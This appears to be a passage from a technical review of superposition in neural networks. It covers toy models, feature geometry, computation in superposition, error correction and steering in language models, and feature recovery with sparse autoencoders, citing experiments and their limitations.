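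These shapes are the best solutions, but training often doesn't find them. Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 small networks at ten levels of sparsity (S), half starting from the hexagon and half from a noisy four-sided figure. The hexagon had the lowest loss when S was 0.964 or higher, a pentagon did at 0.938, and four-sided figures did at 0.811. Networks that began with four sides seldom found the hexagon, often because one or more features started with a small weight and a large negative bias and never recovered. At S = 0.892, the loss varied more between networks of the same shape than between the best pentagon and the best four-sided figure.

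Several groups, including researchers at OpenAI, replicated parts of the original experiments, so the geometry is a reliable property of this model. Whether it extends to other models is doubtful. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it was partly peculiar to their setup, and the quadratic variant tends to form one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

### What correlated features do

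So far the features have been independent, so both are active at once with probability p². If that probability is instead q, the opposite pair has a loss of (1 + I)q/6. For features that never occur together, q is 0 and so is the loss. For features that always occur together, q equals p, and with equal importance the loss is p/3, no better than dropping one of them. Merging the two, with both weights at 1/√2, reduces the loss to p/12, because their average is a good estimate of each.

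Elhage and colleagues found the same tendencies in slightly larger networks. Features that occurred together got orthogonal directions if there was room. With less room, the network placed them side by side, and with even less, it stored only their sum. For example, six features in three correlated pairs formed a hexagon with partners next to each other when the features were sparse. As the features became more frequent, the pairs gradually merged. The networks tended to place features that excluded one another in opposite directions.

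These experiments used simple artificial correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on word occurrences in real text. Each of their 1.6 million training inputs records which of 10,000 frequent words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The features are therefore known, as in the toy model, but their correlations come from language.

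In such data, interference can help. "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", and the network gave the two words overlapping directions, so "December" raised the reading of "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled. The network recovered almost none of the variance of "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but more than half on real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reading. When those surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal.

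This is largely the low-rank compression described earlier, but in a network that can also filter interference. The network's width determines whether compression or filtering dominates. Prieto and colleagues tested 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the directions in the same circle, as a linear network would. With 6 to 10 dimensions it used opposite pairs, and with 12 it made all the directions orthogonal. In the text model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the standard they set, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

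Weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, favours compressing redundant features over filtering. Filtering requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights of n features sum to about n, whereas compressing the features into d dimensions requires a sum of only d. In the text model, words with related meanings formed clusters at 200 dimensions and less clearly at 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together. Other researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, which the usual account of features spreading out to reduce overlap does not explain.

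A meaningful shape can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the compass direction between pairs of American cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated. A map of the country appeared in the network's vectors because the task requires coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22% when only those directions were removed. These directions represent two quantities the network computes with, and they need no superposition.

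*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which arises only because features compete for space, from structural interference, which reflects relations in the data. One way to tell them apart is to train a model several times and compare the results. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports such a comparison for networks with 90 class directions in 30 dimensions, using ten networks for each type of input correlation. The average correlation between networks in their pattern of similarities between directions was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 when the correlations were global. Correlated data can make separately trained models group the same features in the same way, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a direction stands for a single feature.

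### Superposition and the benefits of size

If models lose accuracy because their features overlap, wider models should have lower losses, since they have more room for features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) calculated how much the loss falls as width increases. They used the toy model with features of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of overlap through weight decay. Positive weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the rest. Negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features with overlapping directions.

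In the weak regime, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with width d as 1/d^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. If frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

In the strong regime, the loss comes from squared overlaps, which average about 1/d when directions are well spread out. Doubling the width d therefore halves the loss, and Liu and colleagues observed this for a wide range of frequency patterns. The loss fell faster only when the frequencies were very unequal, with α above about 1.5.

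To compare this with real models, they treated each vocabulary token as a feature and each row of the unembedding matrix W_U as its direction. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted each model's loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^a, where the constant accounts for the unpredictability of text. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06, both near the predicted value of 1.

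The agreement is suggestive, but each part of the evidence has another possible explanation. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so this measurement does not show that training arranged the tokens in any particular way. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the loss depends on depth. Their theory predicts an exponent near 1 only if the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. Tokens are the model's outputs, and the residual stream may contain far more features than there are tokens. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the fits support an empirical connection, but that nobody has yet established its mechanism.

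Weight decay reduced superposition in the study by Liu and colleagues but encouraged clusters of overlapping directions in the study by Prieto and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. When features are independent, a model with smaller weights represents fewer of them, whereas redundant features can share directions that require little weight. Most language models are trained with some weight decay, and its effect on them may depend on how redundant their features are.

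### Why robustness training reduces overlap

Overlap also gives an attacker more ways to change a feature's reading, because interference from small changes in many other features can add up. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to cause the largest error. Training on such examples reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training with changes as large as 80% of the input vector's length.

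In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) attributes the reduction to networks representing fewer features. He trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mix of clean inputs and inputs altered by about 10% of their average length. At all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90, they dropped more features than networks trained only on clean inputs.

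In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, even at the two highest levels, where ordinary training kept all 100. He equates the weak features with the "non-robust" features of image classifiers, patterns that predict the correct label but that a small alteration can destroy.

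However, the setup makes this result likely. With the strong features present, 10% of the average input length is around 1, about five times the greatest strength a weak feature can have. An attacker could therefore fake or erase any weak feature, so a network would gain little by keeping them. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features, but it doesn't show that image classifiers or language models lose features for this reason. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones kept, but this is less certain because the formula given for interference compares the network's dimensions with one another instead of comparing its features.

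### Where language models differ from the toy model

The basic argument for overlap assumes only that features are rarely active at the same time and that a nonlinear step removes interference. Language models plausibly meet both conditions, but they do not satisfy the assumptions behind the particular thresholds and shapes.

The original toy model's most obvious simplification is that features occur independently. A text about music makes many related features likely at once, so the chance that two of them coincide can be far higher than the p² expected if each occurred independently with probability p. The model would then underestimate the errors from directions that look unrelated and miss the benefits of related ones. Real features also differ in frequency by orders of magnitude, so a single model may give some features their own dimension, store others in overlapping directions and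 drop the rest.

The toy model is also trained to reconstruct its inputs, with each error weighted by an importance that the researcher sets. A language model's residual stream need not preserve a property that does not help predict the next token. The model also does not have to read each feature along the direction in which it was written. Later layers can combine several features without recovering any of them, or tolerate interference that a reconstruction loss would penalize.

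The toy model begins with a list of its features, and the columns of W are their directions, so a researcher can check directly which features it dropped and which ones overlap. The studies of more realistic cases keep this advantage by choosing a list in advance. Prieto and colleagues use words, and Liu and colleagues use vocabulary tokens. There is no such list for the internal features of a language model.

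## Reading and computing with overlapping features

A language model's later layers must use the overlapping directions that training has produced. The simplest way to handle interference between them is to ignore small readings.

### One neuron with a threshold

Suppose a neuron reads the feature "music" along its direction w, which has length 1, and outputs

ReLU(w · h − 0.3)

The bias of −0.3 acts as a threshold. Two other features, "tax" and "dance", overlap with "music". Their directions have dot products of 0.1 and 0.4 with w, respectively.

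| Active features (strength) | Reading w · h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| tax (1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| dance (1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| music (1) | 1 | 0.7 |
| music (0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |
| music (1) and tax (1) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The threshold removes the false signal from "tax" but only part of the false signal from "dance". It also erases a weak "music" signal and shrinks a strong one from 1 to 0.7. The next layer can multiply the output by 1/0.7 to restore the strong signal, but a signal that started at 0.5 then becomes 0.29. When "music" is present, the interference from "tax" gets through in full, because the total is already above the threshold.

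Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more present features to be missed. In the earlier example of a million features with 50 active in 4,096 dimensions, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the number of false alarms from about 3,300 to about 3, but also lowers the chance of detecting a present feature with a strength of 0.4 from 82% to 18%.

If features are always fully on or off, two neurons can do better than the simple threshold. If x is the reading, (ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)) / 0.4 is 0 when x is at most 0.3 and 1 when x is at least 0.7, so it removes moderate interference whether or not the feature is present. But this takes two neurons per feature, and even the simple threshold takes one, so an MLP block with 16,384 neurons can't remove interference from a million features this way.

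### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has no shortage of neurons, because its decoder has one ReLU for every feature. It stores features in superposition but does not compute in superposition, which would mean computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that this is possible for logical ANDs. For two features x_1 and x_2 that are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron takes 499,500 neurons. If only three features are on at a time, 5,000 neurons can approximate all the ANDs as follows:

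1. Connect each neuron to each feature with probability 0.1, always with weight 1. A neuron then receives about 100 features, and any two features have about 50 neurons in common.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is the number of its features that are on, minus 1, or 0 if none are on. It therefore responds only when at least two of its features are on.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of the neurons they have in common.

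If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. It outputs 2 if it also receives the third active feature, which happens with probability 0.1, so the average is about 1.1. If only one of the two is on, a neuron outputs 1 for each of the other two active features it receives, and the average is about 0.2. If neither is on, the average is about 0.03. The averages vary from pair to pair, but a cut-off of 0.5 rarely gives a wrong answer. This method depends on sparsity, because with 20 features on at once, a pair with only one feature on would average about 1.9, when the correct answer is 0.

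In the general proof by Hänni and colleagues, the connection probability falls as the layer gets wider, and the error falls with it. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. This result describes very large m. Their proof sketch uses the eighth power, and for 1,000 features log⁸ m is about 5 million, more than one neuron per pair of features.

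The count also assumes that each input feature has its own axis. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the neurons first have to read them with dot products, which introduces interference. The theorem for this case requires about √m neurons, again ignoring powers of log m, while the paper's abstract gives the more conservative figure of m^(2/3).

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair of features. To read one, a probe adds up the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those of the others. A linear probe could therefore detect "French and sarcastic" in a network that never learned the combination and doesn't use it.

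Small errors can grow exponentially over several layers because each layer's input contains the errors of the layer before. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which reduces the interference before the next step. With both kinds of layer, a network of width d can imitate logical circuits with about d^1.5 gates per layer, except on a negligible fraction of inputs. This construction requires on-off features that stay sparse at every step. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the approach from logic gates to many small networks packed into a larger one.

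### The limit on computing

Storing features takes very few dimensions, but Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that computing them takes far more. The reason is that a network's weights have to specify what it computes. Take the task of permuting m features, so that each input feature switches on one particular output feature. There are m! permutations, and specifying one of them takes about m log m bits, or 18.5 million bits for a million features. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least of order m log m weights. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least of order

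√(m log m)

The same bound holds for computing an arbitrary list of m pairwise ANDs, and Adler and Shavit's construction for this task needs only slightly more neurons, on the order of √m log m. The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. *A lay introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"* describes the gain from computing in superposition as basically quadratic and the gain from storing as exponential. For 4,096 neurons, n²/log n is about 2 million, but the unknown constant factor could change this considerably.

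This limit does not contradict the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which makes half a million ANDs available with few neurons. Their count leaves out the weights that read the ANDs, and those weights contain the information about which AND should go where. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a network design that can perform every task in a family. A particular task may need much less. For example, leaving every feature where it is needs no computation.

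### The dispute over trained networks

Hänni and colleagues designed their weights by hand, and researchers have disputed whether training produces anything similar. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a model of "compressed computation" with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. Each input x is usually 0 and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, and its target is x + ReLU(x). A residual connection supplies x, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. Counting only active inputs, a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average squared error of 1/6 on the ignored inputs and 0.083 overall. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

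Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the residual connection, which mixed the inputs because it passed through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. In effect, the neurons were learning the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix that adds a little of every other input. A network can lower its loss by predicting part of this mixture, without computing any more ReLUs.

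Several tests supported this explanation. Networks trained on sparse inputs no longer achieved a loss below 0.083 when M was set to zero. The loss at first fell almost linearly as the entries of M grew from zero. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. They did not fully explain how the network uses the mixture, but these results are hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

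Lucius Bushnaq suggested in a comment that a loss based on fourth powers, called L⁴, might help. Sharing neurons produces many small errors, while ignoring half the inputs produces fewer large ones. An error of 1 on half the inputs has the same mean square as an error of 0.71 on all of them, but its mean fourth power is 0.5 rather than 0.25, so L⁴ favours sharing.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixture. The network still learned half of the 100 inputs and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well with L⁴ loss. Networks trained with the other exponents above 2 that the study tried also learned all the inputs about equally well.

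The L⁴ network assigns each input its own set of 5 to 7 neurons. A positive input strongly activates its set and slightly inhibits the other neurons, which ReLU sets to zero. The output weights read each input from roughly the same neurons that encode it. Since the sets overlap, an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. The network keeps its outputs below their correct values, which limits this leakage much as a threshold does. A simplified version with the same sets and only three adjustable numbers has a loss 13% higher than the trained network's.

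With no mixture to use and only half as many neurons as inputs, the network has to share neurons among inputs to do well on all of them. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer and with a loss chosen to encourage it. This does not show that the original model, which used squared error, computes in superposition, and language models are trained with neither loss. Trained networks may also use other shortcuts. *Computation in Superposition* studied small networks that memorise the names of athletes, and some of these networks combined superposition with an encoding that avoids it. In its pure form, that encoding stores any number of name pairs with two neurons.

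### Error correction in language models

If a language model computes in superposition over many layers, it should remove interference as it goes, so small disturbances to the residual stream should have little effect later on. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 found plateaus, where the output barely changes until the disturbance reaches a certain size. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. A model could be robust for other reasons, but their theory also predicts more specifically that the model should suppress disturbances in arbitrary directions more than those along feature directions, because the latter might be real signals.

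Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They took the residual stream at layer 2 for the last token of short web texts and rotated it by increasing angles towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They ran the remaining layers and measured how far the stream near the end of the model had moved. It hardly moved at small angles, then began to respond as the angle grew. They recorded the angle at which the median response crossed a set level.

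Directions differ in sensitivity, so a fair test has to compare each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. Let a and b be the parts of a disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the amount that reaches the set level on its own. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent r in

a^r + b^r = 1

to the mixtures that just reached the level. If r = 2, only the total size √(a² + b²) matters, and the original directions are no more special than their mixtures. With r above 2, mixtures have to be larger than pure disturbances. For an equal mixture, the size needed is 2^(1/2 − 1/r) times that of a pure one, which approaches 1.41 as r grows. A response with r = 2 also cannot single out more than d directions, which is too few if the features outnumber the dimensions.

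The tests covered three kinds of candidate features. The first was contrastive directions, which are average differences in activations between texts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second came from a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

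| Directions | Mean exponent r (95% interval) | Extra size needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences of random activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The preference for candidate features is small, as the last column (calculated from the mean exponents) shows, but it is consistent. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across different layers, texts and measures of response, and in five other models. It fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated towards random ones. The same happened in a toy network with known features, which suggests that imperfect candidates lead to an underestimate of r.

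The evidence that these models treat some directions specially is therefore fairly good, but the explanation is less certain. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training. Another possible explanation is that real activations lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, and later layers push disturbed activations back towards it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent r, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high r is not enough to identify a feature.

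Ferreira da Silva later applied the test to the token directions proposed by Gurnee and colleagues, using 100 pairs of Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B. He found no sign that these directions are privileged in the model. The result lowered his confidence that they are features, but because other evidence supports them, it also lowered his confidence in the test.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) describes a different kind of correction, in which a layer partly reverses what the layer before it wrote. This occurs in five of the seven open model families studied. The proposed explanation is that layers write several candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. This mechanism would not require superposition.

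### Changing one feature also changes its neighbours

Plateaus matter for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the stream to change the model's behaviour. When Ferreira da Silva steered a Qwen3 model from English to Mandarin, the output began to change at about the angle where the stream's response left the plateau. The effect peaked at around 20 degrees, where about 80% of the output tokens were in Mandarin. Steering therefore often needs large pushes, and a first-order prediction made on the plateau would miss their effect.

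Adding δ units along w_i changes the reading of feature j by δ (w_i · w_j), so large pushes also affect other features. With the million random directions of the earlier example, a push of 1 changes most readings by very little. A push of 10 changes them ten times as much, and this push alone would take about 700 unrelated features, those with an overlap above 0.05, past a threshold of 0.5. A threshold that hides the side effects of a small push may therefore fail to block those of a large one.

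*Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the output, assuming the model reads features along the directions in which it writes them. The part due to the intervention is proportional to δ² times the mean squared overlap, so less overlap should mean less spillover.

To test this, they trained a version of Gemma 2 2B with nearly orthogonal features. They began with a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 dictionary entries and trained it further with a penalty on the squared dot products between entries. They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through it. They kept the dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They did this at three penalty strengths and once without the penalty.

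For each version, they found 12 features that represent men's first names. While the model solved a word problem about someone such as Mike, they switched off the "Mike" feature and added the feature for another name. Across 3,960 such swaps, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. The penalty did not noticeably change how often the model solved the problem. In another example, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

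The penalty can't have made all the features close to orthogonal in the strict sense. With 65,536 directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, even the best arrangement has a mean squared overlap only about 3.5% below that of random directions. The benefit probably came from separating related features, such as the different names, which overlap far more than random directions do.

Other measures of spillover improved less. The share of the original answer's wording that remained in the same order after a swap was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but it was lower with the two weaker penalties, at 0.746 and 0.730. Comparing the features active before and after the swap gave similarly mixed results. The task was also easy, because a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. Miller and colleagues did not test swaps that should change the answer, where spillover would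 be harder to distinguish from the intended effect.

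## Recovering features by sparse coding

Researchers can observe a language model's activations but not its feature directions or strengths, so they have to infer both. Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning or sparse coding.

### The inverse problem

Given many activation vectors h, the task is to find a single matrix D, whose F columns are the entries of a dictionary, and for each h a list z of F strengths, most of them zero, such that

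h ≈ Dz

F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions d. If D were known, the best code for a given h would be the z that minimises |h − Dz|² with at most k nonzero entries. Mendoza-Smith (2026) notes in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that even this search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. In a language model, D is also unknown.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that computes the code in one step and then rebuilds the activation from it:

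z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The columns of W_dec are the learned dictionary. Researchers call the entries of z latents. A latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. In the original version σ is ReLU, and training minimises

L = |h − ĥ|² + α Σ z_i

The second term is the L1 penalty, which pushes the latents towards zero. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. The TopK variant has no penalty, but keeps the k largest entries of W_enc h + b_enc and sets the rest to zero. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

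### A decomposition by hand

Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and the model writes "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1). The token "lion" has both features with strength 1, so its activation is h = (1, 1). Other words that start with L have h = (1, 0). Now take a dictionary with three entries: the two feature directions and the diagonal c = (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1. The activation for "lion" then has many exact decompositions, including these:

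| Decomposition of (1, 1) | Active entries | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of (1, 0) and 1 of (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 of c | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 of (1, 0), 0.5 of (0, 1) and 0.71 of c | 3 | 1.71 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so only sparsity distinguishes them. The row with 1.41 of c has both the fewest active entries and the smallest total strength. The L1 penalty also makes the strength slightly too small. With c alone, the loss is (1.41 − z)² + αz, which is lowest at z = 1.41 − α/2, or 1.31 if α is 0.2. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it needs the right k. If the encoder takes the dot product of h with each entry, it gets 1, 1 and 1.41. With k = 1 it keeps the 1.41 and rebuilds h exactly. With k = 2 it also keeps one of the 1s and overshoots, for example to (2, 1). Trained encoders have separate weights and biases that reduce such errors. Still, Mendoza-Smith cites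 several studies in which replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search improved the reconstruction.

The sparsest answer is wrong here because the model wrote two features, and shrinking the dictionary to two entries does not help. The correct dictionary, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs all the words exactly, but so does (1, 0) and c, which needs only one active latent for "lion" instead of two. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. Its latent for "starts with L" is active on every word that starts with L except "lion", because the "lion" latent now includes that information. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the "lion" example and describes absorption as a known problem. Anyone who used the first latent to detect words starting with L would miss some for no visible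 reason.

### When the dictionary is identifiable

For a known dictionary D, codes with k active entries are unique if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent. If two different codes gave the same h, D would map their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero, and independence rules this out. With three columns in two dimensions, as here and in the earlier examples, the condition holds only for k = 1. Mendoza-Smith proves uniqueness for decoders in which most weights are fixed at zero in a suitable pattern. He presents the theorem as motivation for his design, not as a guarantee for the SAEs he trained, because checking its conditions is NP-hard.

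Identifying D is harder. Reconstruction cannot determine the order of the columns, so *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts an SAE as fully successful if minimising its loss yields the true features up to reordering and unused entries. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method that adapts the encoder's biases recovers all the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. The conditions given earlier included a well-behaved dictionary and inputs that cover every combination of features.

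Language models probably violate the last condition most severely. "Lion" never occurs without "starts with L", which is why absorption was possible. In the extreme case of two features that always occur together, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Even independent features would not solve the problem, because there are about 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 active features out of 16,384, and researchers typically train SAEs on a few billion tokens at most.

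The dictionary an SAE learns may also depend on its random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by adding up 8 features at a time from a set of 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane shared by the other 20, but each latent for those features had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Related features in a language model, such as the months of the year, may be crowded together in the same way.

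Real activations may also contain noise, features that are active on most tokens, and features with more than one dimension. A theorem about the lowest possible loss does not guarantee that training reaches that loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their SAEs to the many local minima of the loss.

### Splitting, dense latents and the remainder

The early evidence for SAEs was mostly that people could interpret their latents. In 2023, Trenton Bricken's team at Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham found that latents in small language models were easier to interpret than neurons. By 2024, researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers. These studies had no list of true features to check the latents against. *Are Sparse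 Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) points out that most evaluations used proxies such as reconstruction error.

A low reconstruction error can come from dividing a feature too finely. Suppose the activation for "poodle" is (1, 0.3) and the one for "terrier" is (1, −0.3). A small SAE might have a single "dog" latent along (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each, or about 8% of the vector's squared length. A larger SAE can have one latent for each breed, which removes the error and still needs only one active latent per token. Paulo and Belrose describe this effect, known as feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace one. They also mention experiments in which a second SAE broke down the latents of a first one. The size of the dictionary therefore partly determines whether "dog" appears as one latent or many, so the number of latents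 does not show how many features the model has.

Some latents are hardly sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that a substantial fraction of latents in the SAEs they examined were active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these dense latents were an artifact of training, they removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The density therefore comes from the residual stream rather than the SAE.

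Many dense latents also have recognisable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every position. Another is active on 16% of tokens and affects the scores of words beginning with R. Of the 100 tokens whose scores it affects most, 98 start with that letter. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. Dense latents therefore tend to come in opposite pairs, and counting latents again overstates the number of features.

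A few of these pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. A pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two concepts each continuation resembled. The judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples of the concepts came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions may work like registers that hold whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that they represent an abstract property that is hard to name. If they are registers, a dictionary that gives each direction the same label in every text would describe them badly.

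SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. Researchers measure this with explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. On layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues obtained values between 83% and 90%. Raising k from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs reduced the unexplained variance only from 14% to 10%.

An SAE that explains 89% of the variance could still miss many features. In the earlier example of 100,000 features, each active on one token in ten thousand, suppose that all have the same strength and contribute equally to the variance. The SAE could then omit 11,000 of them completely. The unexplained 11% may instead consist of noise or of small errors in features the SAE did find, and the total would be the same in each case. Steering experiments often avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction error back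 after changing a latent. This prevents the imperfect reconstruction from altering the model's behaviour, but it does not identify what the error contains.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random weights learn partly different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Many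 unshared latents were still easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues obtained a less pessimistic result for the residual stream. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For every latent in one SAE, they calculated how often the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable, with the rest in between. Training on ten times as many tokens reduced the unstable fraction only to about 8%. The choice of sparsity rule mattered more:

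| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off random sets of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off sets of unstable latents four times as large. They used larger sets of unstable latents because these are active less often. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. They also built a new SAE from latents that had reappeared in many runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the instability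 by training several SAEs and keeping the latents that recur.

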